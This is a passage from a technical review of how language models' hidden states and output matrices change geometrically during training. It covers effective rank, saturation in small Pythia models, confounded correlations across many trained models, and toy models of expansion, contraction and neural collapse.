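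This doesn't settle the question for small models, because the fit used a rank of 2,560 and the models that saturate are much narrower. Izzo points out that 84,000 contexts are few compared with the 300 billion predictions in a Pythia run, so a larger sample might need a higher rank. Izzo also finds that models match the counts poorly for frequent contexts that many different tokens can follow, as one would expect from a bottleneck.

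More fundamentally, the bottleneck limits how low the loss can go, but doesn't by itself explain why the loss should rise. A model that had reached the best loss possible for its width could stay there. For the loss to rise, something must also go wrong with learning. Godey and Artzi show that a narrow model can fail to learn something it could represent. They trained models of width 576 on an artificial language in which each sequence repeats one random token. In principle, a width of 2 would be enough for a loss near zero. Yet learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest vocabularies it failed at every learning rate they tried. This experiment doesn't show that a narrow model would lose what it had already learned.

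### Slow layers in small models

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, looked for a cause in the layers before the output. They compared what the attention and MLP parts of each layer add to the residual stream during training with what they add at the end. Their similarity score is 1 when two sets of outputs have the same arrangement. After 20% of training, the average score for the MLPs was 0.8 in Pythia-2.8B but about 0.5 in the 70M and 160M models.

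They then computed the effective rank of the write matrices as a share of the maximum. This share settled early in larger models and kept falling in smaller ones. Layers that kept a high effective rank also tended to converge early. For attention, this association was perfect in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, though those models have only 6 and 12 layers. For the MLPs, the association fell from 0.63 in Pythia-70M to 0.11 in Pythia-2.8B.

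Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe the association as purely correlational. Saturation may also partly cause slow convergence, because a model's deterioration late in training will make its earlier checkpoints differ from the last one.

### Why one run per size isn't enough

Pythia models of different sizes often differ in depth and learning rate as well as width, and Izzo notes that the two largest also started from wrongly specified initial weights. If small models have both a lower effective rank and a higher loss, any of these differences could be the cause.

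A training setting can create a misleading correlation. Suppose someone trains the same model four times, varying the batch size (the number of sequences the model processes before each update).

| Run | Batch size | Effective rank (share of width) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 40% | 5.0 |
| B | 32 | 50% | 5.1 |
| C | 256 | 70% | 4.6 |
| D | 256 | 80% | 4.7 |

At each batch size, the run with the higher rank has the higher loss. Across all four runs, however, higher rank goes with lower loss (correlation −0.84), because batch size is a confounder: larger batches both raise the rank and lower the loss. Someone who had trained only runs A and D could not discover this confounding.

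### 108 models with different training settings

Kulkarni and colleagues trained six-layer, OLMo-style models on the Pile. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and widths from 64 to 768. For each size, they varied the batch size, weight decay, learning rate, final learning rate and number of training tokens (from 8 to 128 billion).

This gives 18 entries for each of the six sizes, but the same baseline setting appears in all five series, so there are only 14 different settings per size, or 84 in total. The runs with more tokens also use larger batches, so the number of tokens doesn't vary independently.

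The table shows rank correlations between effective rank and loss on the Pile. A negative value means that models with a higher effective rank tend to have a lower loss.

| Adjusted for | Effective rank of the unembedding | Effective rank of final hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.70 | 0.77 |
| Size and tokens, by a linear fit | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Size and tokens, by a scaling law | −0.72 | 0.73 |
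| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

The raw correlation for the unembedding is strong, but after adjustment for all settings it is no longer distinguishable from zero. Kulkarni and colleagues give the adjusted correlation as −0.26 in another table, which is still weak. Adding effective rank to size, compute and tokens also didn't improve predictions of the loss for models left out of the fit.

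The two adjustments for size and tokens give very different results. Kulkarni and colleagues take the high correlation after the scaling-law fit to mean that effective rank captures something beyond size and data. But this correlation is so close to the raw one that the fitted law may have removed little of the effect of size.

Model size can't explain all of the raw correlation, because the correlation was also between −0.61 and −0.71 within each of the six sizes. When Kulkarni and colleagues adjusted for the other settings, the correlation ranged from 0.02 in the 4M models to −0.48 in the 75M models, and only the one in the 75M models was statistically significant. The relation may therefore be stronger in larger models, but the evidence for this trend is weak because there are only 18 entries per size and four or five settings to adjust for.

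Adjusting for the settings can also hide a real effect. If larger batches lowered the loss by raising the effective rank, adjusting for batch size would remove that effect along with any spurious correlation. A weak adjusted correlation therefore shows that the effective rank adds little to predictions of the loss based on the settings, but it doesn't prove that the rank has no influence. Cases in which rank and loss move opposite to the expected relationship are more informative.

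### High rank with high loss, and low rank with low loss

Models of the same size and similar loss can differ widely in effective rank. Among the 28M models with a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of the width. Among the 4M models with a loss of about 6.5, it ranged from 10% to 80%. The models with the highest loss did not have the lowest effective rank.

Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank, especially in small models. As batch size grew, the loss fell and then rose, so models trained with very large batches had a high rank but a relatively poor loss. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that in small batches, frequent tokens dominate the gradient and repeatedly push the rows of the unembedding in similar directions.

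The number of updates may also matter. Training on 8 billion tokens takes about 122,000 updates with batches of 32 sequences, but only about 7,600 with batches of 512. The matrix is random at the start of training and has nearly the maximum effective rank, so its rank may be high after training with large batches partly because it has moved less from its starting point.

Stronger weight decay also raised the effective rank, but the 4M and 8M models reached their lowest loss with the weakest decay, which gave them a very low rank. When the learning rate ended at 10% of its peak instead of falling to zero or 1%, both the effective rank and the loss were higher. Changing the peak learning rate altered the loss considerably but hardly affected the rank.

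Kulkarni and colleagues also compared models that have separate input and output matrices with models that use one matrix for both.

| Model | Separate: rank | Separate: loss | Shared: rank | Shared: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 49% | 6.68 | 56% | 6.78 |
| 28M | 74% | 4.97 | 81% | 5.00 |
| 75M | 85% | 4.62 | 88% | 4.59 |

Larger models have a higher rank and a lower loss, consistent with the raw correlation. Sharing the matrix also raises the rank at every size, but it slightly raises the loss in the two smaller models and slightly lowers it in the largest.

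A low effective rank did clearly hurt performance in one test. When Kulkarni and colleagues compressed the trained models by storing their weights with less precision, the 4M models with weak weight decay went from good to very poor performance. The geometry of the unembedding can therefore affect how well a model performs after compression, even when it hardly affects the loss before compression.

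### Low rank without saturation

To test the explanation of saturation, Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The only difference in architecture was that Pythia computes a layer's attention and MLP in parallel from the same input, while the OLMo model runs the MLP after attention. Pythia-14M's loss rose near the end of training as the effective rank of its unembedding dropped sharply, but neither happened in the OLMo model.

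This is strong evidence that a mismatch between width and vocabulary is not enough to cause saturation, because both models have the same mismatch. It can't identify the actual cause. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the side-by-side layers, and they also found that Pythia-14M's unembedding amplifies its strongest direction much more than the OLMo model's does.

They then trained the OLMo model on 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32. Its effective rank fell much lower, but the loss didn't rise. So the rank can be low without saturation, at least in a run of this length. But the rank declined gradually, whereas Pythia-14M's fell abruptly, so a sudden collapse might still do harm.

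Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that low rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for saturation. Their evidence that it isn't necessary is weaker, because they don't show a model that saturates while its rank stays high. Pythia-410M may be such a model, because its loss rose without the collapse that Godey and colleagues found in smaller models.

### Final hidden states

The effective rank of the final hidden states varied much less than that of the unembedding. Batch size barely changed it, and neither the learning rate nor the number of tokens had a consistent effect. Strong weight decay raised it, and keeping the learning rate high at the end of training lowered it.

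The raw correlation of 0.77 with the loss is compatible with this near-constancy, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. If the effective ranks of three models were 90.1%, 90.2% and 90.3% and their losses 4, 5 and 6, the correlation would be perfect although the effective ranks hardly differ. The correlation for the unembedding has the opposite sign, so neither effective rank can be used in place of the other.

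In other kinds of training, the hidden states can change a lot. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, continued training Qwen3-0.6B in several ways, three times each. In the runs that repeated the same eight examples for 1,000 steps, the loss on other text was 4.43, compared with 2.53 in normal runs. The effective rank of the final states, computed over all tokens, was 329 instead of 175, so treating a falling rank as a sign of degradation would have meant rating the worst models as the best. With a learning rate 15 times the normal value, the loss was 3.15 and the effective rank hardly changed, while the singular-value version of RankMe fell.

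Wang also tested whether such measures give early warning of damage. A monitor that tracked several of them for changes in either direction detected the damage in every case, but it was earlier than the loss on held-out text in only one of nine tests. The direction of the change did help identify the kind of damage, which the loss alone does not do.

### Changing the geometry directly

These results all come from changing training settings and observing the geometry, but a method that targets the geometry itself gives more direct evidence. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, started from the unembedding's gradient, (p − e_y)hᵀ. The entries of p − e_y sum to zero, so the row gradients also sum to zero, and plain gradient descent does not move the average row.

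Adam divides each row's step by a measure of that row's typical gradient size, which is larger for frequent tokens. The steps therefore no longer cancel, and the average row drifts away from the origin. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk changed Adam to divide every row's step by the same average gradient size. They then measured isotropy, which is 1 if the rows are spread equally in all their main directions and near 0 if they lean strongly to one side.

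In a model with 125 million parameters and 20 billion training tokens, isotropy rose from 0.10 to 0.83, while the loss fell only from 3.03 to 2.97. In a model with 760 million parameters and 5 billion tokens, isotropy rose from 0.43 to 0.97, while the loss barely changed, from 2.85 to 2.86. A large geometric change can thus have little or no effect on prediction. Even the first model's small gain might come from the different step sizes rather than the geometry.

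In *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that in small models, the hidden states of different tokens in a text point in increasingly similar directions in deeper layers. They saw the same pattern in four models that differed only in the width of their MLPs, and it was weakest in the largest. They then added a term to the training objective that penalises small angles between hidden states at every layer.

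When Qwen3-0.6B was trained from scratch on 156 billion tokens, the added term raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 34.8 to 36.0. Much of the gain came from TruthfulQA, which improved by 7.4 points, and four of the ten scores fell. This comparison used only one run with the term and one without. The results were more consistent in shorter runs that continued training four existing GPT-2 and Qwen3 models, with three random seeds each. The added term improved the average score over ordinary training in all four. However, a model can improve on benchmarks without a lower next-token loss.

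### Claims that the 108 models leave open

Spreading out the states of intermediate layers may therefore help small models. Kulkarni and colleagues examined only the unembedding and the final hidden states, so their results don't contradict this, nor do they test the association that Diehl Martinez and colleagues found between slow layers and the rank of the write matrices.

Their correlations also compare finished models. Li and colleagues found expansion and contraction within training runs of much larger models. Those changes could follow a regular course even if the final effective rank poorly predicted which of two models is better.

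Effective rank also ignores direction, so the study's results don't extend to measures of alignment, such as the one that Xu found to decline late in the training of small Pythia models. It would be useful to measure alignment in the matched 14M models. If it declined in Pythia-14M but not in its OLMo counterpart, small size alone could not explain the decline.

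## Small controlled models: the order and causes of geometric change

Researchers write the rules that generate synthetic data, so they know in advance how many directions the hidden states need to predict it and which contexts ought to lie close together. Nobody knows this in advance for real text. By training small models on synthetic data, researchers can therefore find out whether geometry changes before a model learns a task, and why hidden states might expand and then contract.

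### Eight tasks with known rules

Billa trained transformers of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters, on eight tasks: copying and reversing sequences, comparison, parity, sorting, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, for a total of 120 combinations of task, level and model size. The models learned 119 of these, meaning that accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row. At the hardest level, the 85M model learned to reverse sequences in 500 steps and to multiply in 43,000.

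The effective rank of the hidden states fell to a minimum within roughly the first 200 training steps. This minimum was about 2 for modular arithmetic in all five models. It averaged 6.2 for sorting and 5.3 for multiplication, and for both tasks it was higher in larger models. Billa conjectures that the minimum reflects how many dimensions a task needs. For example, numbers in modular arithmetic wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a model can arrange them in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

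The value of 2 fits this conjecture well, but the models reached it thousands of steps before they could do modular arithmetic at the hardest level, so the two directions in use at that point may be unrelated to a circle. Checking whether the hidden states are already in clock order at the minimum would settle this.

Billa also describes the collapse as spreading from the top layers down. An earlier version of the paper, *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026), reports this pattern in 28 of 32 task-model combinations, and another version reports it in all 32. Later layers had a lower effective rank at the minimum, with the last layer 30–84% below the first. This evidence shows that the collapse was deepest in the later layers, but not that it started there.

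### Before accuracy, but not before the loss improves

Billa tested whether five measures change before a model learns a task. In the smallest model, effective rank did so in 86% of cases, two measures based on gradients in about 62% and 50%, and the largest curvature of the loss in 17%. The local learning coefficient, which estimates how complex the model is from the shape of the loss around its current weights, did so in none of 24 cases. In a later version of the paper, Billa explains that this coefficient peaks early and then declines steadily, so it has no clear turning point to compare with the step at which the model learns the task.

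For the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), the minimum came first in all 54 combinations of task, model size and random seed at the middle difficulty level. As with Pythia, this order is weak evidence because the collapse comes at the start of every run.

The result also depends on how one defines learning. Billa repeated the comparison using the log-probability of the correct answer, which is closely related to the loss. The table shows how often the effective rank reached its minimum before each milestone on the hard tasks, at all three levels of difficulty. The fractions are of the total rise in log-probability over training.

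| Model | A quarter of the rise | Half of the rise | Three quarters of the rise | 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405K | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8M | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4M | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 25M | 0% | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| 85M | 0% | 22% | 78% | 89% |

The log-probability had always completed a quarter of its rise by the time the effective rank reached its minimum, and in the three largest models it had usually completed half. Billa prefers accuracy as the criterion because a model halfway through the rise still answers at most 15% of questions correctly. That is reasonable for dating an ability, but it means the geometry changes before the answers become correct, not before the predictions start to improve.

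In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari found no delay on a different task, predicting line breaks in synthetic text with lines of fixed width. A small transformer trained on this task came to arrange its hidden states along a curve that tracks the number of characters in the line so far, and the curve formed at about the time the model's predictions became accurate. The two changes may have coincided because Chaudhari measured the particular structure that the task needs.

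### What carried over to Pythia

Like the small models, Pythia collapsed early and partly recovered. The order of the seven text sets by effective rank was also nearly the same in all three Pythia models that Billa measured, and identical at 160M and 410M. Ordinary text had the highest effective rank and arithmetic one of the lowest. The number of prompts may account for part of this order, because some sets had as few as 16. If each prompt supplies one hidden state, a set of 16 prompts can't have an effective rank above 16.

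The timing of individual abilities in the small models did not hold in Pythia. In Pythia-160M, effective rank tended to change after performance on a task did, and results for Pythia-410M were mixed. Only the ordering problems in Pythia-2.8B had a clear gap between the two changes, of about 49,000 steps. Billa attributes the difference to the training data, since the small models trained directly on the tasks, whereas Pythia trained on text without separate tasks.

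Even in the small models, the effective rank at the minimum predicted the order of learning poorly. It separated easy tasks from hard ones, but the definitions of the tasks already do that. It correctly ordered 52% of pairs of easy tasks and 69% of pairs of hard tasks, where guessing would give 50%. When a pair of tasks changed order between two model sizes, the effective rank predicted the change only 26% of the time.

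### A toy model that expands and contracts

Billa's experiments show when the effective rank changes, but not why. Li and colleagues propose a cause, using a model simple enough to analyse. Each context has a d-dimensional feature vector, which represents its final hidden state, and each token has a row in an output matrix. As in a language model, a token's logit is the dot product of its row and the feature vector. The features are a linear function of the input, and the inputs are perpendicular to one another, so changing one context's features doesn't affect any other's.

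Let F hold one feature vector per row, W one token row per row, and A one prediction error p − e_y per row. Gradient descent with learning rate η then gives

dF/dt = −ηAW and dW/dt = −ηAᵀF.

Under these equations, FᵀF and WᵀW change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. Once both are large, this difference is small by comparison, and the features and the output matrix stretch along nearly the same directions. Li and colleagues assume that the difference is zero from the start, which makes the match exact.

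They then derive how fast each singular value grows:

dσ_i/dt = g_i σ_i,

where g_i is large when the remaining prediction errors line up with direction i. A direction that is already long therefore tends to grow faster, which they call selection bias. But growth in proportion to length can't change the shape of the cloud by itself. If every g_i is the same, all the singular values grow by the same factor and the effective rank stays constant. Expansion requires the weaker directions to have a larger g_i, and contraction requires the opposite.

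The table shows this for two directions with invented growth rates, each held for three units of time. Its effective rank comes from the squares of the singular values.

| | g_1 | g_2 | σ_1 | σ_2 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| After expansion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 1.58 |
| After contraction | 0.3 | 0.1 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 1.25 |

In the toy model, token frequencies make the growth rates change over time. Frequent tokens contribute more to the gradient, so their features and output rows separate first, while the two sets of directions line up. The cloud then expands as predictions for the frequent tokens become more confident. Rare tokens separate last, when no unused dimensions are left, so the model has to encode them along directions it already uses. After about 200 steps, the largest singular value grows faster than the second, and the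 effective rank falls.

Li and colleagues tested both conditions by removing them one at a time. With equally frequent tokens, the effective rank kept rising. It also kept rising when the model had three dimensions for four tokens, which is enough because only differences between logits affect the predictions. Replacing the next-token loss with a squared error also removed the contraction. When the frequencies were unequal, the model trained with squared error learned only the most common tokens.

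### How well the toy model fits Pythia and OLMo-2

Both conditions hold in Pythia and OLMo-2, because token frequencies in text are very unequal and the vocabulary is far larger than the width. The toy model can therefore explain why all of these models go through the same phases. A byte-level language model would be a good test. It has only 256 possible next tokens, so a width of 512 would leave no bottleneck, and the final hidden states should expand without contracting afterwards.

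The effective rank alone can't show how the clouds in real models contract, but the toy model suggests one possibility. Its dominant direction outgrows the other, so the clouds can contract without losing variance in any direction.

If contraction stored information about rare tokens in the dominant directions, removing those directions should lower accuracy, but it barely changed accuracy on SciQ. Measuring the loss on rare tokens after the same removal would be a more direct test.

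Li and colleagues propose that the contraction in Pythia is connected with learning to use longer contexts. In the toy model, where contexts have no length, the contraction comes from learning rare tokens. One could distinguish these explanations by splitting the loss of Pythia checkpoints by token frequency and by context length, and checking which part improves most during the contraction.

The paper calls the assumption of perpendicular inputs unrealistic. Under this assumption, learning what follows "She poured the milk into the" has no effect on the model's prediction for "He poured the tea into the", although the two contexts share most of their words.

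### Grouping that the labels do not reward

Shared words are central to *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026), which examines why language models place long contexts with similar meanings close together. Nearly every context of more than a few words occurs only once in the training data, followed by a single token. Two such contexts with similar meanings usually have different next tokens, so the loss does not directly reward placing them close together.

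For classifiers, theory predicts a very different arrangement called neural collapse, in which the final hidden states of all examples with the same label converge to a single point. The points for different labels are all equally far apart, so the distances between them don't reflect how similar the labels are. Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020 in classifiers that they kept training after the error had reached zero.

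Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on three synthetic languages in which they knew which contexts were related. In the simplest, a context consists of a unique number, a word for a shade of colour and a word for a variant of a shape. The model has to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle" or "blue star". There are 800 contexts, 100 for each label. Nothing in the loss makes "red circle" more similar to "red square" than to "blue star".

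At each stage of training, the researchers correlated the similarities between hidden states with two ideal patterns. In the first, similarity depends on how many attributes two contexts share, and in the second, only on whether they have the same label. The correlation with the shared-attribute pattern rose early, almost to 1 in some models, and then declined, while the correlation with the label pattern kept rising. Larger models showed larger rises and declines, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the early grouping by shared attributes. This grouping also appeared when the researchers compared only contexts with different labels.

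The second language has simple sentences, in which the classes of the subject and the verb together determine the class of the object. The third has nested phrases, and a word's position in the tree determines which earlier word matters. Models trained on these two languages showed the same early grouping but changed less completely afterwards. On the nested language, models of width 8 and 16 kept much of the grouping until the end of training.

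### A four-context example

In a simple example, four contexts have the labels "red circle", "red square", "blue circle" and "blue square", and their hidden states all have length 1. If colour determines one coordinate and shape the other, the four states form a square. Under neural collapse, they form a tetrahedron with all corners equally far apart. The table compares the losses using a fixed output matrix, in which each label's row is its one-hot vector minus the average of the four one-hot vectors.

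| | Grouped by attributes | Neural collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from "red circle" to "red square" | 1.41 | 1.63 |
| Distance from "red circle" to "blue circle" | 1.41 | 1.63 |
| Distance from "red circle" to "blue square" | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| Effective rank | 2 | 3 |
| Loss | 0.80 | 0.67 |

With equal logits, the loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39. Grouping by attributes therefore achieves most of the possible improvement, and neural collapse achieves the rest. The loss can keep falling while the arrangement first reflects the meanings of the contexts more closely and then less closely.

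To explain why grouping comes first, Zhao and colleagues analyse a model without attention, which adds up one learned vector per word and rescales the sum to length 1. Each training example moves the vectors of its words towards the row of its label. The word "red" occurs in two of the four contexts, so it moves towards the rows for both "red circle" and "red square". From a nearly neutral starting point, one step moves the "red circle" state by an amount proportional to

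3w_rc + w_rs + w_bc,

where w_rc, w_rs and w_bc are the rows for "red circle", "red square" and "blue circle". Its own row counts three times because the unique number, "red" and "circle" all move towards it. The row for "blue square" doesn't appear because the two contexts share no words.

After this step, contexts that share no attribute are 1.34 times as far apart as contexts that share one. The ratio would be 1.41 in a perfect square and 1 in a tetrahedron. With three contexts per label, the ratio is already 1.40. The grouping is therefore a side effect of learning from contexts with words in common.

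Later the unique numbers become important because they let the model adjust each context separately. Colour and shape vectors alone could never produce a tetrahedron in this additive model. Zhao and colleagues prove that training ends in neural collapse if it reaches the lowest possible loss. The proof requires the rescaling to length 1, and without the rescaling, the grouping remains.

### Neural collapse and real text

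Models like Pythia can't reach this end point for all tokens. A space with d dimensions can hold at most d + 1 equally spaced points. For Pythia-410M the limit is 1,025, but its output matrix has 50,304 rows. Real tokens also differ greatly in frequency, and many contexts have several plausible continuations. Zhao and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 passes over the same examples, whereas language models usually see most of their text once. They leave open whether the later change would occur with fresh data.

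Neural collapse also can't explain the late contraction in Pythia and OLMo-2, because in this setting it raises the effective rank. The rank rises from 2 to 3 in the four-context example, and from about 3.8 to 7 for the ideal patterns with eight labels. Neural collapse is also unrelated to the fall in effective rank at the start of training, which has a similar name.

Measurements that seem to show neural collapse in language models also need careful interpretation. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) argues that the variation among hidden states with the same label is stored information rather than a sign of unfinished collapse. It also withdraws some earlier claims about equal spacing, because they follow from subtracting the mean. For example, when the four contexts form a tetrahedron, the cosine between any two states is −1/3. When they form a square, the cosines from "red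 circle" to the other three are 0, 0 and −1, which also average −1/3, so the average cosine can't distinguish the two arrangements.

The explanation for the early grouping is more likely to apply to language models, because contexts in real text share words. But training on real text also favors grouping directly, because short contexts recur with different next tokens. For example, "poured the milk into the" and "poured the tea into the" may both continue with "cup". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these short contexts could start the grouping in language models. Researchers can't separate the two causes by studying open models, which train on both kinds of context at once. They could separate them by training a model on synthetic text in which no context recurs and each example appears only once.

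The results on width resemble Xu's for Pythia, at least superficially. In the nested language, wider models ended up closer to the arrangement that the labels determine, and in Pythia only the wider models kept distances that fit the output matrix. But the synthetic models had widths of 8 to 256, and all of Xu's Pythia models are wider.

### Token distances and prediction error

The studies so far concern the hidden states. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, asks what accurate prediction implies for the rows of the output matrix. Two tokens are similar in this analysis if they occur in similar contexts, as "cup" and "glass" do. Let H be the Hellinger distance between the contexts of two tokens, which is 0 if the tokens occur in the same contexts equally often and 1 if they never share a context. Let D be the squared distance between their rows. Under certain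 regularity conditions,

√(1 − e^(−cD)) − √(ε/p) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − e^(−CD)) + √(ε/p),

where ε is the model's prediction error, p is the frequency of the rarer token, and c and C are constants. As ε falls, the distance between the rows has to follow the similarity of the contexts more closely.

The guarantee is much stronger for common tokens. If ε is 0.00001, the error term √(ε/p) is 0.1 for a token that appears once per thousand tokens, and 1 for a token that appears once per hundred thousand. Since H always lies between 0 and 1, the bound rules out no values in the second case. The average frequency of a token in Pythia's vocabulary is about one in fifty thousand, and most tokens are rarer than that.

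Wang also trained a small model on synthetic sequences with 16 groups of tokens, without group labels. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the distances between their rows had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts. This was measured after training, so it shows that next-token prediction can recover such relations, but not that they improve steadily as the loss falls. The bound doesn't guarantee steady improvement either, because it only limits the error in the distances, which can rise or fall within that limit. Comparing the rows of common and rare tokens across Pythia's checkpoints would show how closely the rows follow the loss in practice.
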